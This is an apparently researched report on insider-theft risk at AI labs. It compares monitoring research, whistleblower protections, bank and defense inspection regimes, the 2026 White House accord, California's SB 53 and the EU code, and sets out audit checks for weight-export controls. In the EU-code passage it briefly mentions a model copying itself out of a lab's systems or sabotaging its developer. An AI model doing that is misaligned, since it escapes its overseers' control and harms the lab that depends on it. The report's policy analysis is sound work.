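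Leaders resist controls because of competition, but many controls take little time. At the example lab, which has 2,000 employees, two-person approval would use as much staff time as two full-time employees. A lab that loses its best method to a rival also loses the lead it was rushing to gain. However, leaders can see a delay in this month's launch schedule and may never find out about a theft.

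### Does monitoring make people behave better?

Insider-risk programs monitor employees' downloads, logins and messages on the theory that people who expect to get caught will behave. *Cleaning House* (2015), by Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee, supports this theory. It examines 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters, such as canceling a bill after the customer paid in cash. The restaurants adopted the software at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. Identified theft fell by about 22 percent and revenue rose by about 7 percent, mostly because waiters who already worked there changed their behavior.

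Chase Thiel and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in *Stripped of Agency* (2023). They surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those under monitoring were more likely to ignore instructions, take unapproved breaks and steal office equipment. Because employers may simply monitor badly behaved staff more closely, the researchers also ran an experiment with about 200 workers. They told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, gave everyone a chance to cheat, and found that the monitored half cheated more. They concluded that people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct, and that the effect weakens when people believe their employer treats them fairly.

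Monitoring seems to have a small average effect across many workplaces. In a 2022 meta-analysis of dozens of samples, Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar found a correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and harmful behavior at work, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance, and a slight one between monitoring and higher stress.

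These results can be reconciled. The restaurant software targeted one kind of theft that left a clear record, and waiters could see what would get them caught. Employees can't tell this when a company broadly monitors everything they do. A lab could expect an alert on exports of model weights to deter people, since the rule is obvious and few people have a reason to break it. Scoring 500 researchers on their working hours and the tone of their messages is more likely to annoy them. None of the studies involved espionage, and a trained agent probably responds to surveillance differently from a waiter.

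Resentment also weakens a security office that depends on tips, as Lockheed Martin's did. If colleagues think a report will ruin an innocent person, they will keep quiet, and the office will lose information that software can't collect, such as a recruiter's offer made at dinner.

### What the China Initiative did to scientists

In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft linked to China. It later also targeted academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or affiliations. In 2021 Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, although many of the others were abroad and out of reach of American courts. The department ended the program in February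 2022. The department's national security chief said he had found no racial bias in the prosecutions but accepted that the program had created a harmful perception of bias.

In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues measured the program's effect on scientists. Between December 2021 and March 2022 they surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent at US universities. Seventy-two percent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had won federal grants wanted to avoid applying for them. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer. But the researchers also used the addresses on published papers to track where scientists worked, and found that departures by scientists of Chinese descent rose 75 percent after the program began.

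The pandemic and better jobs in China could explain some of those departures. Ruixue Jia and colleagues partly addressed this problem in a 2024 study of a related campaign, the National Institutes of Health's investigations into grant holders' undisclosed foreign ties. They compared American life scientists who had co-authors in China to similar scientists with co-authors in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, even though hardly anyone in it was under investigation.

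AI researchers may be less easily frightened away, since 87 of the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed in America. Potential newcomers seem more hesitant. The Economist found that 68 percent of the 2025 conference authors with first degrees from Chinese universities had remained in China after graduating, up from about a third in 2019. Suspicion in America can't be the only reason, because China's universities and companies have improved so much.

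Linwei Ding's theft from Google shows that the problem behind the China Initiative was real. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a New York Times report carried by The Star, calls Silicon Valley's fears of such theft "not unfounded." But a program named after one country frightened far more people than it prosecuted, and frightened researchers are less likely to tell a counterintelligence office that a recruiter has approached them.

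### When confidentiality silences safety concerns

OpenAI used to give departing employees an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who didn't sign risked losing equity they had already earned, as Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

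Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company released most former employees from the promise not to criticize it. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could also penalize staff who went to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

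A ban on criticism does not protect model weights. An ordinary confidentiality agreement already covers training methods and code, so the ban adds restrictions only on opinions and embarrassing facts. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar distinction in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and accepted that companies could still protect their trade secrets.

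The distinction is less clear in the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024. In early 2023, a hacker copied details from an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data was stolen and they believed the hacker had no government ties, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Fortune (2024) connects the breach to Aschenbrenner's later complaints. He wrote a memo calling the company's protection against foreign spies badly inadequate and shared it with board members.

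Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI's personnel department had formally warned him for taking the memo to the board, and that the company cited the memo as a major reason when it fired him. The official ground was a leak. He had sent three outside researchers a document about preparing for advanced AI, after removing what he considered sensitive, and he said colleagues often sought feedback this way. OpenAI said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

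Outsiders can't settle which version is right, but both sides agree that the employee had both complained about security and shared an internal document with people outside the company. This combination will come up again, because people worried about a danger look for someone to discuss it with. It came up in the fall of 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust. A lab that has the criticized managers investigate such an employee will struggle to convince anyone that the investigation was fair, even if it was.

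California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, legally protects some of these employees. Developers of the largest AI models may not punish covered employees for reporting, or use contracts to stop them from reporting, when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest companies must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update anyone who files a report every month, and inform their directors every quarter.

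The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many ordinary researchers and contractors. Reports may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. Sending a document to three outside researchers would not be protected. A complaint about weak security might be, if it showed that the company was ignoring the security practices it had published under the act. Older California law protects a wider group of employees, but it covers reports of legal violations, and a dangerous practice may be legal.

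### Whether the benefit is worth the cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found their experts strongly divided over measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Most people on both sides accepted that security was needed and that strict measures would have these drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the drawbacks in a particular organization. The experts also split by profession over soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that these were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against states.

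The example lab shows how such a disagreement can persist among people who accept the same facts. In that example, which uses invented figures, dividing the researchers into five projects prevented the theft of about two projects a year. If the division slowed all research by 5 percent, the lab would waste about $25 million in salaries, so the division would be worthwhile if each stolen project cost the lab more than about $13 million. If research slowed by 20 percent, each stolen project would have to cost more than about $51 million. Somebody who thinks a training method is worth $30 million would support the division at a 5 percent slowdown and oppose it at 20 percent. Salaries also understate the cost of slower research, because a slower lab may lose its lead even if nothing is stolen.

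Much of the cultural objection doesn't apply to controls on model weights. Strict controls would fall mainly on the example lab's 40 administrators, who don't publish the weights or discuss their contents informally. The conflict is mostly about ideas, so a lab can restrict access to its weights while it is still debating controls on ideas.

Having no formal program isn't necessarily kinder to researchers. After a leak, managers without written rules will still suspect people, and they may start with whoever has a foreign passport or a reputation for complaining. By contrast, bank employees have no reason to feel accused when they take two weeks of mandatory leave, because everyone in the same job has to take it.

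### Design choices that reduce the conflict

A lab can start by publishing its monitoring rules to its staff, including what the software records, who can read those records, how long the lab keeps them and what triggers a review. This helps a thief slightly, so the lab can keep the exact thresholds for review secret. The lab should also tell people when an investigation has cleared them, unless that would expose another case. Thiel's finding about fairness suggests that this openness could reduce rule-breaking as well as resentment.

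Researchers should help write the rules for ideas and be able to challenge those rules. A team that thinks a restriction is pointless could ask for a decision within ten working days, and the restriction would lapse if nobody defended it. Requests to publish could have a similar deadline. These deadlines would force the security office to explain what a rule protects, and would keep restrictions from piling up just because nobody had time to remove them.

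The most important choice is to keep safety reports separate from insider investigations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place whistleblower protection at level 2, one level before a full insider-risk program becomes essential. This order makes sense because employees need a safe way to raise concerns before the lab starts watching for leaks.

The office that receives safety reports should answer to a board committee and have no role in security or research management. Its staff need permission to read the lab's secrets, so that an employee can explain a danger fully without sending documents to anyone outside. Security staff should have no access to the reports, and monitoring software should not record who contacts the office. The lab should also give employees a written list of the authorities they may contact directly. These protections would not excuse an employee who copied model weights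 to a personal drive, even if the employee called it whistleblowing.

Some people who file reports will still be investigated by coincidence. If 20 of the example lab's employees reported safety concerns in a year, and its software wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent staff each month, about two of the 20 would be flagged for reasons unrelated to their reports. The investigations would look like retaliation to them and their colleagues. An outside lawyer with access to both sets of records should therefore check whether an employee has filed a report before the lab disciplines them. If so, the lawyer should find out what started the investigation, whether the managers accused in the report had any part in it, and how the lab treated other employees who broke the same rule.

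## Outside inspection, reporting duties and penalties

A lab can introduce two-person approval one year and stop enforcing it the next. Bank managers may also be tempted to let a control lapse, but they know an examiner will come, ask for the records and report to the board.

### How a bank examiner tests a control

Government examiners visit most US banks about once a year, or every 18 months if a bank is small and well run. Under the FDIC's *RMS Manual of Examination Policies* (2025), examiners check at each visit whether the bank meets minimum standards for safe operation, including standards for internal controls and auditing. The standards set goals but let each bank choose its methods, so examiners have to judge whether those methods work.

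An examiner might read the bank's policy on large payments, choose 30 of them from the past year, and follow each one from the customer's request to the reconciled accounts. If the policy requires one person to enter a payment and another to approve it, but the same employee did both for four of the 30, the examiner knows the rule isn't working, even if no money is missing.

Some managers resist writing policies, often at small banks that one or a few people control. The FDIC acknowledges that these managers are hard to persuade while the bank is healthy. It says that when examiners find problems, a lack of written goals and limits on authority is nearly always an important cause. This claim comes from the agency's experience rather than a study, but it explains why examiners ask for the policy first.

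The examiner records serious deficiencies in a report to the bank's board and rates the bank from 1 (best) to 5. A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premium and delay a merger. If the bank doesn't fix the deficiencies, regulators can order it to do so, fine the people responsible, or remove an officer or director. Directors can also be personally liable for gross negligence. The people who could waive a control therefore risk their own money and jobs.

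Regulators can go as far as limiting a bank's size. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and controls. The limit stayed in place until June 2025. But examiners had been slow to act. In 2017 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency reviewed its own work and found that in early 2010 its staff had known of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices and hadn't followed them up properly.

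### The duty to report suspected insiders

A bank that suspects a crime against it generally has to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury. The duty begins at $25,000 if the bank has no suspect and at $5,000 if it can identify one. There is no minimum if the suspect is one of the bank's own directors, officers, employees or agents, so the bank has to report a teller who steals even $40.

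The bank has 30 days from detecting the facts to report them, and must promptly tell its board about the report. It may not tell the suspect, even if the suspect is a director. Federal law protects the bank from lawsuits over what it reports.

The rule makes it much harder to let a thief resign quietly. Many employers in ACFE's fraud survey never reported the fraud to law enforcement. An AI lab that catches an engineer with copied training code can usually keep the matter to itself, as OpenAI did with the 2023 breach of its internal forum.

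A similar reporting duty would work for the theft of model weights, because a transfer to a personal account leaves evidence that an investigator can check. It would work less well for the theft of ideas, because a lab might have only a suspicion to report. If reports were kept secret to protect the investigation, as they are in banking, an innocent researcher could not answer the accusation, whereas a broker at least gets a copy of the Form U5.

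### How the government reviews a defense contractor

DCSA, the agency that oversees contractors with classified work, usually gives notice of a review but can arrive unannounced. Its reviewers examine the company's computer systems, interview employees, and compare the written procedures and latest self-inspection with what they see on site.

The interviews matter because a program's documents can look fine when the program isn't working. A Lockheed Martin finance manager didn't know he should report a paid consulting offer. His training records would have satisfied a reviewer who looked at nothing else, but a reviewer who asked him about such offers would have learned that he didn't know the rule.

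DCSA rates a contractor superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. After either of the two lowest ratings, it returns to check for improvement, and it can warn the government customers whose secrets are at risk. It can also invalidate the company's facility clearance, which generally stops the company from winning new classified contracts. If DCSA revokes the clearance, the company's classified work ends, and a missile maker could lose most of its income.

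Chipmakers have no such outside inspector. A customer such as Nvidia gives them unreleased designs and can send its next order elsewhere if the designs leak, though few factories can make the most advanced chips. Courts and national-technology laws add to the pressure, but most of it comes after a loss. AI labs' customers worry mainly about their own data. They often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a company's controls over the systems it uses to serve customers. A lab could earn a good report even if the accountant never examined its research network.

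### What makes security rules take hold

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines how other industries get companies to pay for security they would otherwise skip. The study counts seven sets of US rules, though its overview lists eight. Two of the eight cover defense contractors, and the others cover chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear power, health records, payment cards, and cloud services sold to the government.

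They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few were current employees of AI labs, and the interviews mostly covered how the government could help labs with security. The findings about what makes rules work are therefore based mainly on documents from the other industries.

Mitch and colleagues concluded that rules need an overseer with authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for those who don't comply. Where one of these was weak, more companies fell short. The electricity industry ran a voluntary program for years, and some companies didn't fully follow it. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. Health regulators had authority over more than a million organizations but too few people. Their investigative staff shrank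 by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to as few as 60 at one point, while data breaches rose sharply.

The most useful finding for AI labs is that companies' assessments of their own security can miss basic failures. In the early years of the health privacy rules, regulators relied mostly on self-assessments. When they began auditing a sample of organizations, they found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department found the same problem among contractors who certified their own cybersecurity. A 2019 audit found that some let users log in with only a password. The department now makes many contractors hire an outside assessor before they can win a contract.

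Outside checks can also be poor. Some tools used to scan companies that handle payment cards missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious unfixed problems received certificates.

Regulators in these industries rarely used their harshest penalties, and usually gave a company a list of problems and a deadline. That seems to work only if the company expects a harsher penalty for not fixing them. A defense contractor can escape that threat by giving up classified work, and a lab that earns most of its money from ordinary subscribers could do the same.

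The evidence that inspection makes companies follow rules is stronger than the evidence that the rules prevent theft. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which approach produced the best security.

They sketch three possible systems for AI: mandatory federal standards, standards for labs that sell to the government, and certification by an industry group. They expect the mandatory version to give the most protection and impose the highest costs. Labs would report serious security incidents within 72 hours, and fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million. A fourth option, close to what the United States has chosen so far, leaves labs to regulate themselves with government help.

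### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Some reports list xAI, SpaceX's AI business, instead of SpaceX. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

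The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those the companies have now accepted:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

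The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish. It also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what counts as independent, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a lab's controls and then judge them, or accept a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions.

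None of the accord's four parts mentions theft by employees. The controls concern what models can do, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether they break into systems on their own. An auditor could do everything the accord describes without checking any access lists. The reporting that the administration's AI task force demanded in October didn't cover employee theft either. It concerned rogue behavior by models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

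An executive order of June 2026 aims to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). In August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier AI developers, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, but kept it private, so the public can't tell whether it covers insider risk.

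### Security duties in California and the European Union

California's SB 53 covers insiders in one phrase. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties." But each developer decides how strict its framework will be. A lab could promise protection only against employees who have no access to the weights, and it would comply by keeping that promise.

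The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires labs that sign its safety and security chapter to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. The measures include background checks on people who could access unreleased model weights. The code also treats a model that copies itself out of the lab's systems or sabotages its developer as an insider threat. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. But the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, so a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way.

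| | White House accord | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it mention insiders? | No | Yes, for unreleased weights | Yes, for unreleased weights |
| Does it protect research ideas? | No | No | Not specifically |
| Must an outsider check the insider controls? | No | No | In some cases |
| Must a lab report stolen weights? | No | Only if the theft leads to death or injury | Yes, generally within five days |
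| What is the largest penalty? | None | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

California's reporting rule wouldn't cover most thefts. If an administrator sold a lab's weights to a foreign company and nobody got hurt, the lab wouldn't have to report the loss as a critical safety incident.

### What an auditor should ask to see

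The accord's signers already have to hire auditors, so they could add insider controls to the audit contract. Four requests would reveal a good deal.

| What the auditor requests | What to compare it with | How a paper program would fail |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of two-person approvals, and every export of weights | The servers' own records of what happened | Some exports have no approval, or the approver answered within seconds |
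| Leave records and exceptions | Activity on the absent person's accounts | An administrator on leave logged in on the third day, or gets an exception every year |
| Access lists | Current jobs and projects, from the personnel department | People can still read the files of projects they have left |
| Closed investigations | Evidence that didn't come from the suspect | Investigators accepted the employee's explanation and checked nothing |

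The auditor has to choose the samples, because otherwise the lab can hand over its 50 cleanest approvals. The records should also come from a system that the administrators can't edit.

At the example lab, 40 administrators who each take five gated actions a day would generate about 50,000 approvals in a working year of 250 days (all invented figures). If 5 percent of the approvals broke the rules, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those. If a thief had made a single improper export, the same sample would have about a 0.1 percent chance of including it. Random sampling can therefore reveal careless habits but would almost certainly miss a single theft, so the auditor should look at every export.

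Access lists are easier to check completely. The example lab's researchers change projects 1,500 times a year. If managers forget to remove the old access in one case out of ten, 150 permissions a year stay active after they are no longer needed. A program that exists mainly on paper might have a signed annual review of every list, but the signature is weak evidence of a real review if the manager renewed every name.

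An empty file of closed cases is also a bad sign. If the lab's software should have flagged about 22 people but the security office has no cases, somebody may have switched off the alerts or stopped reading them. The auditor could check by staging a suspicious but harmless download, with permission from the lab's leaders, and seeing who responds.

For ideas, an auditor can confirm only that the lab limits who learns them and that employees know how to report an approach.

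### The case against mandatory inspection

The accord leaves these checks to each lab's discretion. A law could require them, but cost is an obvious objection. If the four checks took two auditors six weeks at $400 an hour (all invented figures), the bill would be $192,000. A lab that trains large models could easily afford that, but a startup would find it much harder to pay and would also have to keep the records the auditors want. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly startups with fewer than 50 employees, regard the security rules for defense work as a significant barrier. A law could exempt small developers, but one of them might have a research idea worth stealing.

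Inspectors can also leak information. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because its staff had obtained stolen lists of the audits its regulator planned to inspect and had altered past work before the inspectors arrived. Government files can also be stolen. In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people.

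A lab can limit what an inspector could leak. An inspector can check approvals and access lists without seeing the weights or methods they protect, so the lab can show project code names and keep the records on its own computers. The inspector's findings are harder to protect, because a list of failed controls would help a thief. If one agency inspected every lab, a spy in that agency could learn the weaknesses of all of them.

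The most serious objection for AI is probably that rules age quickly. The Department of Homeland Security went more than ten years without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. AI rules could become outdated much sooner. In the mandatory system that Mitch and colleagues sketch, the strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold that California uses. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a model that needs 10^26 calculations today would need only a quarter of that in 16 months, so it would fall below the threshold even though its theft would be just as dangerous.

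A rule is less likely to become outdated if it describes a result. "No one person can export the weights" will still make sense after the hardware changes, while a limit of one megabyte per second may not. But an inspector needs more skill to judge a result than to check a number, and two inspectors may disagree. An overseer can also lose its authority. The legal authority for the US chemical-facility security rules expired in 2023, and the government can no longer enforce them.

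These objections are weakest for model weights. Inspectors could, without seeing any research, check who can copy the weights, who approved each copy and whether those people take leave. Inspecting the controls on ideas would bring outsiders much closer to the secrets.
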